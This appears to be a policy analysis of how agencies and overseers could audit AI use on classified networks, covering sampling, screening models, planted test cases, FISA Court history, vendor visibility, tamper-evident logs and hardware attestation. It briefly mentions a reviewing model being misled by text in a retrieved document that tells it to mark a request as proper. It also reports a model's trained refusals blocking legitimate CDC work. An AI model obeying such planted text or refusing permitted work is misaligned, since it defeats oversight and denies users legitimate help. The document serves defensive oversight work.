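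Auditors can gain more by reading the rest of a user's requests after they find a violation. Finding one of the heavy user's violations would then lead them to all 300, and they would have to read at most 3,000 more records. Without this step, they might record only one error.

Sampling by user doesn't help much with an analyst who misuses the model once in 3,000 requests. A random sample of five of that analyst's requests would include the improper one about one time in 600.

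AI agents create another kind of cluster, because one request to repeat a task every night can produce more than a thousand searches a month. If auditors sample individual searches, they may read dozens that came from the same request and miss the work of analysts whose requests produce fewer. It is better to sample the original requests, then use the request number in the log to find and examine the searches that followed from each.

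### Automated screening and false alarms

Software can examine every request, so it may find misuse too rare for a random sample to catch. But when misuse is rare, even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose analysts send 10 million prompts, 100 of which are misuse. A screen that catches 90 percent of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of proper prompts will flag 90 cases of misuse and about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 proper prompts. Reviewers will receive about 10,090 alerts, fewer than one in a hundred of which is misuse, and the other ten cases of misuse will produce no alert.

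The screen is still useful. Reviewing every alert, at ten minutes each, would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one person's working year, and would find up to 90 cases. Spending the same time on 10,090 prompts chosen at random would give reviewers about a 10 percent chance of finding even one.

The false alarm rate largely determines whether the agency has enough reviewer time to use the screen. If the rate were 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, reviewers would face about 100,000 false alarms and need nearly 17,000 hours to check them. An agency therefore needs to know how often a product flags proper prompts, even if the supplier advertises that it catches 90 percent of misuse. The agency should measure both rates on its own analysts' requests, since ordinary intelligence work is full of words like "bomb" and "target" that would be unusual elsewhere.

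False alarms do harm besides taking up time. A reviewer who investigates one may read private material about an American for no good reason, and an analyst who is questioned about proper work may stop doing it. Reviewers who dismiss about 110 false alerts for every real one may start dismissing alerts without thinking.

The FBI has been slow to automate its audits. In 2023 the privacy board advised it to explore "secure automated review and machine learning" to supplement manual auditing. Congress then ordered a study of technology that could monitor the FBI's compliance in near-real time. ODNI concluded in May 2025 that the FBI lacked the resources to introduce this technology within a year.

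The FBI's internal auditors got a dashboard, the Query Navigator, which lets lawyers and managers view and tabulate recent queries. Their training tool, the Query Assistant, comes closer to screening queries. A user enters a proposed query with its label, purpose and justification, and the tool rates it as low, medium or high risk and explains why. It can also compare the query with past violations the government reported to the FISA Court. The FBI planned to launch the Query Assistant in August 2025.

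Comparison with past cases should work well for recurring mistakes, such as searches to vet informants, but is less likely to catch a new kind of violation. One witness told the inspector general that the scores might be inaccurate and that staff might rely on them too much, for example by abandoning a proper query that the tool rated high risk instead of improving the written reason for it.

### Ranking alerts and using a second model

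Auditors could apply similar scores to completed AI requests and read the highest-scoring ones first. If 60 of the 90 real cases in the example were among the 1,000 highest-scoring alerts, reviewers would find two-thirds of what the screen caught with about a tenth of the work. They could stop there or continue, depending on how many real cases they were still finding.

The ranking should reflect possible harm as well as the likelihood of a violation. Reviewers should read a request with a 5 percent chance of being an improper profile of a senator before one with a 50 percent chance of containing a mistyped case number. They should also read a random sample of low-scoring alerts. Otherwise they would miss any type of misuse that the software always scores too low.

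A second AI model could do much of the reading. A simple screen checks only the prompt, but a model can also read the analyst's stated reason, the case file and the searches that followed. In the shipping company example, it could detect that the agent had searched for a reporter's travel records and that nothing in the file linked the reporter to smuggling.

Suppose the second model reads all 10,090 alerts, keeps 85 of the 90 real ones and clears 95 percent of the false ones. Human reviewers would receive about 585 alerts, roughly one in seven of them real, and could read them all in about 100 hours. But the second model would have dismissed five real cases, and it could not recover the ten that the screen missed unless it also read unflagged prompts.

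A model that reviews its own work, or the work of a closely related model, may repeat the same mistakes. If both treat a reporter's contact with a foreign company as suspicious, the reviewer will approve searches the agent should not have run. A different model is safer, although it may share some of the weaknesses. The reviewer can also be misled by an analyst's persuasive false reason, or by text in a retrieved document that instructs it to mark the request as proper.

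For each decision, the second model should identify the rule it applied and the document that supports its conclusion, so that a person can check both. People should make the final finding, since a violation may have to go to a court and may affect someone's career. They should also judge a random sample of the cases the model cleared, without seeing its answer. If they often disagree with the model, either it is reviewing poorly or the rule needs another worked example.

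### Measuring what reviewers miss

Sampling the unflagged prompts will not show how many cases the screen missed. In the example, ten improper prompts remain among nearly 10 million. A random sample of 30,000 would have a 3 percent chance of including any of them.

Auditors can get better evidence by mixing invented records of misuse into the log entries that go to the screen and the reviewers, then counting how many are identified as violations. The records should involve fictional people, so the test exposes nobody's private information.

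Suppose auditors plant 200 cases and the review process catches 153, or 76.5 percent. If reviewers found 60 real violations in the same period, the auditors might estimate that there were about 78 in all and that 18 went undetected.

That estimate holds only if the planted cases resemble the real ones. Suppose there were 50 planted cases in each of four categories: unjustified searches on named Americans, undermarks, invented case numbers, and requests that single out a person by description. The process might have caught all 150 in the first three categories but only three of the 50 requests by description. The average would still be 76.5 percent, but for every real request by description that reviewers found, they would probably have missed about 16 more. Auditors should therefore report a separate catch rate for each category.

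The FBI's history is a good source of test cases. Auditors could adapt the donor search, the searches on murder victims' relatives or the vetting of informants into requests to an AI model. They should also plant proper requests that look suspicious, such as a well-founded search on a politician whom a foreign intelligence service is trying to recruit. Otherwise, reviewers could get a perfect score by flagging everything.

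Someone other than the reviewers should write the planted test cases and keep the list of them. That person must remove them before the agency calculates its compliance rate or notifies a court. The cases also need to be replaced regularly, since reviewers and software developers will learn to recognize old ones. A high catch rate is evidence only about the kinds of misuse in the test, because no one can plant a kind they haven't thought of.

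Comparing two independent reviews of the same real records can help estimate how many violations both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 violations, another finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 24 of the first reviewer's 40, or 60 percent. If the second reviewer's 30 are also 60 percent of all violations, the total is about 50. The two reviewers found 46 between them, so both missed about four. The true number missed will be higher if some violations are hard for anyone to spot.

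The FBI's internal auditors and the Division both reviewed all the labeled U.S. person queries in 2024–25, which might have allowed such an estimate. But the inspector general decided that comparing their results was impractical. The two offices checked for different things, and each office's assessments could influence the other's. The Division's lawyers consulted the internal auditors' worksheet before contacting a user, to avoid asking the same questions twice, so agreement between the two offices is little help in estimating what both missed. An agency could get most of the benefit of a second review without doubling its staff's work by having two reviewers judge the same few hundred AI requests each quarter and record their findings before they compare notes.

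## Who does the checking and who is told

A second reviewer helps only if both reviewers can see what happened and are free to report it. Since 2020, the National Security Division and the FBI's own Office of Internal Auditing have both regularly audited the Bureau's searches of Section 702 data. The two offices read many of the same records but differ in independence, access, skill and staff.

### Two audit offices

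The Division can disagree with the FBI more easily because its lawyers work outside the Bureau and no FBI manager controls their careers. They know the law well because they represent the government before the FISA Court, and they see how the CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center search the same kind of data. They found most of the known query violations.

They did so without an account on the FBI's main search system. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the FBI sends the Division a log of queries every week. If an entry is unclear, the lawyers ask the FBI's auditors for background or email the user and copy an FBI lawyer. This works for unjustified searches, because a few questions can show that the user had no facts to support the search, but it works badly for a feature like the participants filter, which left nothing in the log to ask about.

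The Division's independence also has limits. Both the Division and the FBI answer to the Attorney General, and the Division's lawyers consult the FBI's lawyers before formally notifying the court of a violation. The Division may also have to ask a judge to renew the program a month after reporting the FBI's failures to the same judge.

The FBI's audit office can get information inside the Bureau more easily, but it has never had a full staff. During the inspector general's review, the office's national security unit had three employees (a unit chief, a technology manager and a supervisory auditor) and three contract auditors. More than a dozen positions were vacant. Candidates for some of them were waiting for background checks when the administration froze civilian hiring in January 2025. The contract that supplied half the unit was due to end in 2026.

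Those six people had to audit every labeled U.S. person query as well as the FBI's targeting, its handling of data and its applications for court orders. In about five years the unit had started ten audits and finished five. Its staff had backgrounds in fields such as accounting and information technology, and the office had no lawyer of its own. Division witnesses doubted that the office had the expertise to decide alone which queries the government must report to the court. The Division could have helped with this sooner, but it began sharing all its violation notices only in June 2025, at the audit office's request. Those notices show how the Division and the court have applied the rules in past cases.

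The office has also lost standing. When Attorney General William Barr authorized it in 2020, he specified that an assistant director would lead it. In March 2025 its staff learned that the FBI would eliminate that post and move the office into the Inspection Division. The assistant director resigned in April, and an acting section chief took over. The inspector general found the auditors diligent and competent, but he could not yet judge the effect of the move. An auditor lower in the hierarchy will probably find it harder to tell a senior official that a favored practice breaks the rules.

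Congress had expected the FBI's internal auditing to replace the Justice Department's. Under the 2024 law, the Department's duty to audit every labeled query would end in April 2026, or sooner if the Attorney General certified that the FBI had its own process. The inspector general advised the Division to continue its full review anyway, and the FBI said it would cooperate. That review now depends on policy and budgets. The Division had already warned that it might change its schedule for reviewing field offices because of staffing.

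An agency could easily understaff its AI audits in the same way. If six auditors each spent 1,700 hours a year reading records, at ten minutes each, they would get through about 61,000. Analysts who send 15,000 requests a day would produce 3.75 million in 250 working days. The auditors would read about 1.6 percent of those requests and have no time left to visit offices, test the software or write reports.

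### Reviews that rely on other reviews

The inspector general is more independent than either audit office. For the 2025 review, which Congress ordered, the inspector general's staff interviewed 26 people, read internal documents and watched demonstrations of the search systems. They did not judge any individual query, so the review was not a third examination of the FBI's queries. They accepted the Division's legal decisions because they regarded its lawyers as the department's experts. That was a reasonable use of limited time, since the inspector general had 545 days to cover every reform in the law.

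The review also showed the limits of an inspector general's influence. Dan Bongino, who became the FBI's Deputy Director in March 2025 and so approved the most sensitive queries, declined an interview. The inspector general did not try to compel him, mainly because he had held the job for only a few weeks of the period under review. The inspector general also recommended that the FBI record the sensitive requests that the Deputy Director turns down. The FBI refused, saying this would take resources without protecting anyone's privacy. The inspector general replied that a spreadsheet would be enough, but could not order the FBI to keep one.

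The privacy board was in an even weaker position. President Trump removed three of its members in January 2025, which left it without a quorum. Its third study of Section 702, published in April 2026, listed one member, Beth Williams. According to a footnote, the report contains the staff's analysis, and no quorum of the board had voted on it. Nobody had to defend the report's conclusions to colleagues who disagreed, and no member published a dissent, though a full board might have reached the same conclusions.

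Staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded that the FBI's compliance was high, citing the inspector general and the FISA Court's 2025 opinion. But their public summary gives the government's own assurance that it was using its expanded power to compel companies only as narrowly as it had promised Congress. The staff had access to classified information and sent Congress a longer version, so they may have checked more than they could publish.

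The board's staff cited the inspector general, who relied on the Division, so several favorable reports can rest on the same evidence. If an agency has several bodies overseeing its AI use, at least one should examine the original records. For example, an inspector general could review 300 requests that the regular auditors had passed, without seeing the auditors' findings.

### Telephone records, 2009

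The FISA Court can order an agency to explain itself, but it usually relies on the government to describe how a secret system works. Three times between 2009 and 2017, it discovered that a description it had relied on to approve surveillance was wrong.

From May 2006, the court let the NSA collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed which numbers had been in contact and when, but not what anyone said. Analysts were allowed to search the archive for a number only if they had specific, stated reasons to suspect it was linked to terrorism.

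The NSA also kept an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism staff, and its software compared each day's new phone records with the list. The agency had told the court that every number on the list met the suspicion test. In January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list (11 percent) had met it.

Lawyers from the Justice Department's National Security Division learned of the problem around the time of a briefing at the NSA on 9 January 2009, and the department notified the court six days later. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re production of tangible things*, the department acknowledged in its notice that the searches contradicted the court's order and the sworn statements of several officials. By then, the court had been renewing the program for more than two and a half years based on a false description.

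The NSA said its staff had thought the restriction applied only to records already in the archive, not to checking new records as they arrived. The FBI later made a similar assumption about the participants filter. The NSA also said that no single person had understood the whole system. Judge Reggie Walton was not persuaded, and on 2 March 2009 he ordered the government to get the court's approval for each number it wanted to search, except in emergencies. Lawfare's *Latest NSA Documents IV Things Get Worse* calls his order caustic in places.

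### Internet collection, 2011

The NSA collects some Section 702 data from the cables and switches that carry internet traffic, a method called upstream collection. The court had understood that this produced individual messages to, from or about a target. A message was "about" a target if, for example, it contained the target's email address.

The equipment captured whole internet transactions, which can contain many messages. If a target's address appeared in one email on a page showing someone's inbox, the NSA could receive everything on the page, including messages between two Americans in the United States.

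The government first admitted this in a letter of 2 May 2011, according to emptywheel's *The 2011 Disclosures* (2013), a blog post that lists the dates given in the court's opinion. Section 702 was then almost three years old. Bates (2012) noted in *Memorandum Opinion* that the misrepresentation also covered collection under earlier powers, including a temporary law from 2007.

When Judge John Bates asked for more information, NSA analysts read a random sample of about 50,000 transactions. From the results, Bates estimated that the agency was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. Common Dreams (2013) put the number at up to 56,000. Lawfare pointed out that this was a tiny share of the total, since upstream collection supplied about 9 percent of the 250 million internet communications the NSA acquired each year. On those figures, roughly one in 400 upstream communications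 was domestic. But the court had never approved any collection of domestic messages, and the number of people affected could still be large.

In October 2011 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court held that the NSA's procedures for handling this material violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. Judge Bates wrote that the collection was "fundamentally different from what the court had been led to believe", as quoted in Truthdig's *Judge Calls Out Feds for Repeated ‘Misrepresentation’ in Secret FISA Court*. He added that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major program. The NSA tightened its procedures, and the court approved them that November.

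### NSA searches of Americans' data, 2016–17

The new procedures barred analysts from using an American's name, address or number to search upstream data. The court renewed the program on that understanding. In October 2016 the government told the court that NSA analysts had been running such searches far more often than it had previously disclosed.

The NSA's inspector general and its compliance office had found the searches when they reviewed records from 2015. The government did not mention these reviews at a hearing on 4 October 2016, and reported the problem about three weeks later. Judge Rosemary Collyer blamed the omission on an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA. The restriction had been in force for nearly five years when the court learned how often analysts broke it.

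In 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages "about" its targets, a substantial change that the agency made itself and not because of a penalty. Congress has since banned the practice. The blog emptywheel criticizes Collyer for imposing no consequences and for not considering whether to appoint an outside lawyer to argue against the government.

### Why the court found out late

Government staff, not judges, first discovered the problem in each of these cases. They could question the system's operators or examine its records. The court helped later by demanding explanations. In 2011 its questions led the NSA to take the sample that showed how many domestic messages it was collecting.

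People still disagree about whether the government misled the court deliberately. Lawfare noted that Bates credited the government with disclosing its error but called it a "misrepresentation". The emptywheel blog accuses the NSA of trying to hide the later violations. Confusion plausibly explains what happened in 2009 and 2011, when the agency seems not to have fully understood what its own equipment did. It is a weaker explanation for 2016, because NSA reviewers knew about the searches before the hearing. For someone designing an audit, honest mistakes are as serious as deliberate deception, because a judge who receives a false description will approve the wrong thing even if the description was sincere.

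Congress has tried to make the court less dependent on the government's account. The 2024 law requires outside experts, called amici curiae, to take part in the yearly Section 702 proceedings. In 2018, amici proposed that FBI staff write down the reason for a U.S. person query before seeing its results. The court approved of the idea, and the FBI adopted a version of it the next year. But amici probably find it easier to challenge a legal argument than to detect a false statement about software they cannot use.

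Descriptions of AI systems will go out of date even faster. Suppose an agency truthfully tells a congressional committee that its model can search two databases, and a contractor connects a third six months later. The committee now has a false description.

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), the law professor Nicholas Caputo proposes two safeguards for AI in ordinary government agencies that would also help here. Each system would have a dossier recording its purpose, versions, evaluations and monitoring, and a rule would specify which model changes are important enough to require a new legal process. For such a change to a classified system, the agency could have to send its overseers a corrected description before analysts use the new version. Overseers should also watch someone use the system, because both the alert list and the participants filter came to light through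 contact with the people who ran them.

### How long the public waits

Congress and the court usually learn of violations well before the public does. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the government released Bates's 2011 opinion in August 2013, almost two years after he wrote it, in response to a request from the Electronic Frontier Foundation. It published Collyer's 2017 opinion about two weeks after she issued it, so a long delay is not inevitable.

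The FISA Court's opinion of 17 March 2026, on tools for filtering Americans' messages, has taken much longer. The Justice Department gave it to Congress in April, but it was still not public by 15 May, the deadline set by the Senate Intelligence Committee's leaders, according to Demand Progress' *Trump Admin Misses Friday Deadline to Declassify Alarming FISA Court Opinion* (2026). In a letter of 3 June, Wyden (2026) told other senators that they could read his classified account of the opinion before they voted, but the public could not read it.

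In October, after the statutory deadline had also passed, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff asked the Director of National Intelligence and the Attorney General to respond by 6 November, explaining the delay and naming the officials responsible, VPNLab.io reported. EPIC sued because the government had not answered its October Freedom of Information Act request for the opinion.

The opinion may reveal how agencies analyze intercepted messages, so Demand Progress goes too far in arguing that the only reason for secrecy is to cover up wrongdoing. But that risk does not explain why the government could not publish a redacted version within six months, when it released the 2017 opinion in two weeks.

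Records of individual violations are even harder to get. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has sued the FBI for them several times. On 18 March 2026 a federal judge, James Boasberg, gave the FBI until 10 April to process 28 pages about violations, including correspondence with Congress. Patrick Eddington (2026), in *Trump DOJ Continues To Withhold FISA Section 702 Noncompliance Records*, writes that the FBI appears to have finished its review by 23 March but sent nothing until 13 April, two days before the House was due to vote on Section 702. Cato received 14 heavily redacted pages, and the FBI withheld the other 14 in full.

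Another of Cato's lawsuits, filed in October 2024, concerns records from June 2023 to August 2024. *FISA Section 702 Noncompliance Records* (Eddington, 2026) reports that the FBI estimated in a June 2026 court filing that about 39,650 pages might be relevant. The FBI planned to make its first monthly release, of 128 pages, that August. If every later release were the same size, it would take almost 26 years to finish, so outsiders cannot rely on information requests to learn about recent misuse. The page count is a poor measure of the number of violations, since some pages are probably duplicates and one incident can generate many documents.

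Most misuse of AI on a classified network would never produce a court opinion, so the law that requires the release of important FISA Court opinions would not apply. An agency could still publish yearly counts of AI uses reviewed, violations found and people affected, as ODNI already does for some surveillance. Such counts would rarely reveal a target or a method.

### Who oversees classified AI

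Several existing bodies can examine classified AI use, but their powers come from general laws on intelligence and government, not from a system built for AI.

| Role | FBI searches of Section 702 data | AI on classified networks |
|---|---|---|
| Checks inside the agency | Office of Internal Auditing | AI officers, compliance staff, and privacy and civil liberties officers |
| Regular audits from outside the agency | National Security Division | No general counterpart |
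| Special investigations | Justice Department inspector general | The inspector general responsible for the agency |
| Judge who receives violation reports | FISA Court | None, unless the use involves data or powers that the FISA Court supervises |
| Congress | Intelligence and judiciary committees | Intelligence committees for intelligence work, armed services committees for military operations |
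| What an agency must report | Any violation of the court's terms or the law | Unlawful intelligence activities, and some breaches of executive orders and directives |

The most important gap is in the second row. The National Security Division can look into AI that queries Section 702 data, but no similar office outside the Pentagon regularly reads the prompts of military analysts who use a model on purchased location records.

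Inspectors general could fill part of this gap, because they can investigate secret programs and employ cleared staff. The NSA's inspector general helped find the searches that the court had not known about in 2016. But an inspector general usually examines a few subjects at a time and does not read logs every week. The Secretary of Defense and the CIA director can block certain investigations by their inspectors general on national security grounds, although Congress must then be notified. Inspectors general can also be dismissed, and in January 2025 President Trump removed more than a dozen of them, including the one at the Pentagon.

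Agency AI officers often have to promote AI as well as control it. Caputo notes that an April 2025 White House budget office memorandum directs agencies to accelerate their use of AI. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which announced the 2025 contracts with AI companies, is supposed to spread AI through the department. An official whose success depends on more people using a model has a reason not to look hard for misuse.

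The budget office's rules also leave out AI in national security systems. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", but that public list does not cover classified networks.

The Biden administration wrote separate rules for those networks. Its October 2024 national security memorandum on AI came with a framework that prohibited some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their right to free speech. The framework required agencies to list their high-impact uses each year, test those systems and monitor them. Chief AI officers could waive some of the requirements but had to keep track of the waivers. The annual lists would have given an auditor a starting point, but the rules relied mostly on agencies to supervise themselves.

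It is unclear how much of this still applies in late 2026. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum. He then told his advisers to review the actions taken under that order and to have agencies suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his policy of promoting American AI. The memorandum was a presidential directive, so he could replace it without Congress, and a replacement could be classified. An auditor should ask each agency for the directive it currently follows, its list of high-impact systems and its waivers, and should treat failure to produce the list as a problem in itself.

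General reporting duties apply with or without the memorandum. The National Security Act requires the president to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities and to report illegal ones promptly. A separate executive order requires intelligence agencies to notify the Intelligence Oversight Board, part of the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, of activities they believe may be unlawful. The Pentagon has its own procedure for "questionable intelligence activities", which also covers breaches of department policy.

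These duties would apply to an NSA analyst who had a model build a profile of a former spouse from intercepted messages. They fit other cases less well. If a combat unit let a model choose targets with less human control than department policy requires, commanders might treat it as an operational matter rather than an intelligence activity. Congress requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but those reports need not describe an individual model's misuse. If an agency broke only the usage terms in its contract, none of these general duties would require it to tell the company.

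Congress could create a new watchdog, but it would have trouble protecting its members from dismissal by the president. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress shield the heads of expert agencies from dismissal. A law that let the president remove members of an AI oversight board only for misconduct would probably now fail in court. Congress can still give reviewers a right to see the logs, a separate budget and a duty to report directly to its committees. Those measures would not prevent a dismissal, but the committees would already have the reviewers' findings.

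A reporting rule for classified AI could copy the FISA Court's Rule 13(b) and extend it to all three kinds of misuse. Within five working days of discovering a suspected violation, the agency would tell its inspector general and the relevant committees what it knew. Within 60 days, it would send a fuller account, including how many people the misuse affected and whether the agency had previously described the system correctly. For a breach of usage terms, it would also notify cleared staff at the AI company. A short first notice would prevent a repeat of the government's eight-month delay in reporting an FBI violation. The Division showed that early notice is practical when it told the court about the participants filter before it finished investigating.

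## Checks that do not rely on the agency's own account

A reporting rule covers only the violations an agency finds and admits. Other parties, such as the AI company that supplied the model or the firm that hosts the computers it runs on, could hold evidence the agency doesn't control. But an AI company usually sees much less on a classified network than in its ordinary business.

### What an AI company can see

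When a business customer sends a prompt to a model in the AI company's own cloud, the company can usually store the prompt, scan it for banned uses and suspend the account. The company sees less when the model runs on computers that other people control.

| Where the model runs | What the company can usually see | What it can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own cloud | Prompts, answers and accounts, unless the contract limits this | Block a request or suspend an account |
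| A government cloud run by another firm | Whatever the host and the agency pass on, such as usage totals | Ask the host or the agency to act |
| A network cut off from the internet | Nothing, unless its own cleared staff work there | Change the next version of the model |
| A device in the field, such as a drone | Nothing, unless someone sends back the device's records | Change the next version of the model |

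These settings overlap in classified work. A secret network can have its own cloud, which an analyst uses like any other but which sends nothing to the AI company's offices. So even if a contract specifies a cloud, the company may not be able to read the prompts.

OpenAI relies on cloud-only deployment, its own safeguards, and engineers and safety researchers with security clearances to enforce its terms with the Pentagon. The safeguards include classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers into acceptable and suspicious ones. OpenAI says this arrangement will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits on surveillance and weapons. It also says that keeping its models off devices in the field rules out fully autonomous weapons.

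This account does not specify whether OpenAI's staff will see what the classifiers flag. A company can supply a monitor without seeing its results, as Anthropic has done. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California listed the facts that neither Anthropic nor the government disputed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security agencies, has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block a request.

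Those scores would be valuable to an auditor. The screen that produces them already runs on the network, so a cleared inspector general could ask for the highest-scoring prompts immediately.

Even if OpenAI receives every alert, its cleared staff could check only a fraction of the traffic. More than 1.3 million people used the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform in its first five months and sent tens of millions of prompts, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. Twenty million prompts over five months would be about 190,000 per working day. Ten engineers who each read one prompt a minute for eight hours would get through 2.5 percent of them. Classifiers would have to screen the rest, and they may not distinguish a table of purchased location records from any other table of numbers.

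### What Anthropic knew about the Pentagon's use

People close to the negotiations disagreed in early 2026 about how much of the Pentagon's operations Anthropic could see. One source told Axios that "the whole game" was making sure the deployed system was safe and then overseeing how people had used it, but doubted that Anthropic could see enough to be comfortable with every use. A second source said that Anthropic did have visibility and was confident that the Pentagon followed the company's policies (Axios, *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*).

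The court record supports this doubt. In April, Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington that it could not see its models or use a "kill switch" on them once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Lin found in August that Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts, alter or shut down a deployed model, or enforce its usage terms by technical means.

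Anthropic had a reason to stress that it couldn't see how Claude was used, because the Pentagon's case against it rested on the fear that it might interfere. But the government had the opposite interest and did not dispute the point, which makes the finding strong evidence. The confidence that Axios heard about probably came from trust in the customer or information from contractors. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said an Anthropic executive had spoken to a software vendor and questioned one use of Claude. The company will learn about very few particular uses if it depends on conversations like that.

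Anthropic can still shape a model before delivery. A deployed model doesn't change on its own, and a new version must pass tests by the Pentagon and the cloud hosts before anyone uses it. Refusals that Anthropic trains into the model would therefore work even on an isolated network, but they can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

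### Whether a company would act on what it saw

A company that discovers misuse has to decide whether to confront a large customer. Anthropic says its designation as a supply chain risk has cost it billions of dollars in business and hurt its reputation before a planned stock market listing, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk for refusing a contract term. A company that accused the Pentagon of breaking an agreed term would have reason to expect similar treatment.

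A company whose researchers might quit over a surveillance scandal does have some reason to look for one early. In 2018, Google engineers protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, and the company decided not to renew the contract. But this pressure depends on employees finding out, which is much less likely when the work is secret.

Competition also weakens any one company's position. In spring 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its secret and top secret networks for "lawful operational use". Michael said that depending on a single supplier would be irresponsible, and that the suppliers now included makers of open-source models, which a customer can run without the developer's involvement. An agency that found one company's monitoring inconvenient could move its work to a model that nobody outside the agency monitors.

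OpenAI would have to detect a violation before it could use its right to end its contract, and ending a contract does not remove a model from a network. When the government cut ties with Anthropic in February 2026, President Trump gave agencies up to six months to phase out its products and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help. Defense Secretary Hegseth had earlier raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to obtain Claude without restrictions. A company's threat to end its contract is weak if the government can keep using the model for months or compel the company to supply it.

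The appeals court's decision makes the strongest technical remedy look dangerous too. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. That worry is reasonable when a model is helping a unit under fire. It applies much less when an analyst is building a profile of an American from purchased records, because an hour's delay would rarely do any harm. A contract could let a company suspend a surveillance project but forbid it to interrupt a combat operation.

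A cleared engineer who notices misuse may discuss it only with people who hold the right clearance and need the information for their work. The government decides who gets a clearance, and the company's lawyers and most of its directors may not qualify. The engineer may therefore be unable to tell anyone who can end the contract. To prevent this, the contract should name at least one cleared executive with authority to invoke its penalties and a cleared lawyer who can advise on them.

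### How phone and email companies compare

Phone and email companies have worked with secret surveillance for much longer, and they can contest orders before the FISA Court. Yahoo did so in 2007, under the law that preceded Section 702, and lost in 2008 after the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. Such challenges are rare. When the FISA Court reviewed the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in August 2013, it noted that no company had contested an order, although the program had run under court orders for seven years.

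An email company knows which accounts it has handed over, so it could see that something was odd if the government ordered messages from 40,000 accounts when its certification seemed to justify 40. But a company can't see how the government uses the data afterward. A phone company that delivered its records every day in 2008 had no way of knowing about the NSA's alert list, and an email company could not have noticed the FBI's searches for campaign donors.

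An AI company is closer to the part that went wrong, because its product does the searching. With access to the prompts, it could see the analyst's question, the names the model looked up and the answer. It would know less than an email company about where the data came from and whether an agency had collected it lawfully.

An AI company also has less leverage than an email company, because the government can take its analysis to another AI company within weeks. Only Google can hand over the messages in a Gmail account, so the government can't avoid a legal challenge from Google by going to a competitor. An email company that objects to an order can ask a judge to review it, whereas an AI company that suspects a breach of its usage terms must argue with its own customer. Congress could give AI companies a similar way to seek court review by letting them take suspected violations to the FISA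 Court, which already handles classified disputes with private firms.

### Logs that show later changes

Some checks need no cooperation from the AI company. The simplest protects the log from later editing.

It relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from any piece of data. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly work backward from the fingerprint to an unpredictable text, or write a second text that matches it.

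In a hash-chained log, the computer calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it. If *H* is the hash function and *e*ₙ is entry number *n*, then

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ).

Suppose someone deletes a reporter's name from entry 500 of a log with 15,000 entries. The fingerprint of entry 500 changes, which changes the fingerprint of entry 501, and so on to the end of the log. An auditor who recalculates the chain will get a final fingerprint that differs from the one the agency recorded that day.

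An agency that controls the whole log could change an entry, recalculate the chain and record the new result. To prevent this, the agency has to send the latest fingerprint to someone outside its control, such as the inspector general or a congressional committee. A typical fingerprint is 64 characters long and reveals nothing about the log, so the agency could send one every hour. After that, it could not change an old entry without creating a mismatch with the fingerprints it had already sent.

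The chain proves that nobody has changed or removed an entry since the last deposit, but someone could still alter entries during the hour before a deposit. It also can't show whether an entry was true when the system made it, or reveal actions the system never logged. If the FBI had chained its query log throughout the ten years of the participants filter, every fingerprint would still have matched.

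An agency can follow privacy rules that require deletion without breaking the chain. The system can store a prompt's fingerprint in the chain and the prompt itself elsewhere. When the agency has to delete the prompt, the fingerprint remains and the later entries still match.

### Proving which model and software ran

An auditor may have tested a version of the software that logs everything, but an agency could run a different version in daily use. Hardware attestation can detect the switch.

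A chip that supports attestation contains a secret key that its manufacturer installed. When the computer starts, it takes a fingerprint of each program before running it, including the AI model and the logging software. For each check, the auditor sends the computer a new random number so that it can't replay an old answer. The chip signs this number and the fingerprints together with its key. The auditor then checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the approved versions.

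A valid attestation result is good evidence that the machine loaded the approved model and logging software. Auditors can use it to confirm that analysts use the same version they tested through their own account. It doesn't cover a second machine in another room, and attestation alone doesn't record what analysts asked or why.

The check also depends on the chip being trustworthy. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that some security features of this kind are already common in AI chips, but warn of unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers. Because an agency physically holds its machines, a determined insider has more chances to tamper with them than a remote hacker would. For most audits, though, the more likely problem is an administrator who installs an unapproved update, which attestation should catch.

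### Comparing logged use with computing time

If the approved software fails to log an entire category of use, neither a chained log nor attestation will reveal it. Reconciliation might, because it compares the log with a second measure that someone else keeps. A bank does much the same when it compares its withdrawal records with the cash left in an ATM.

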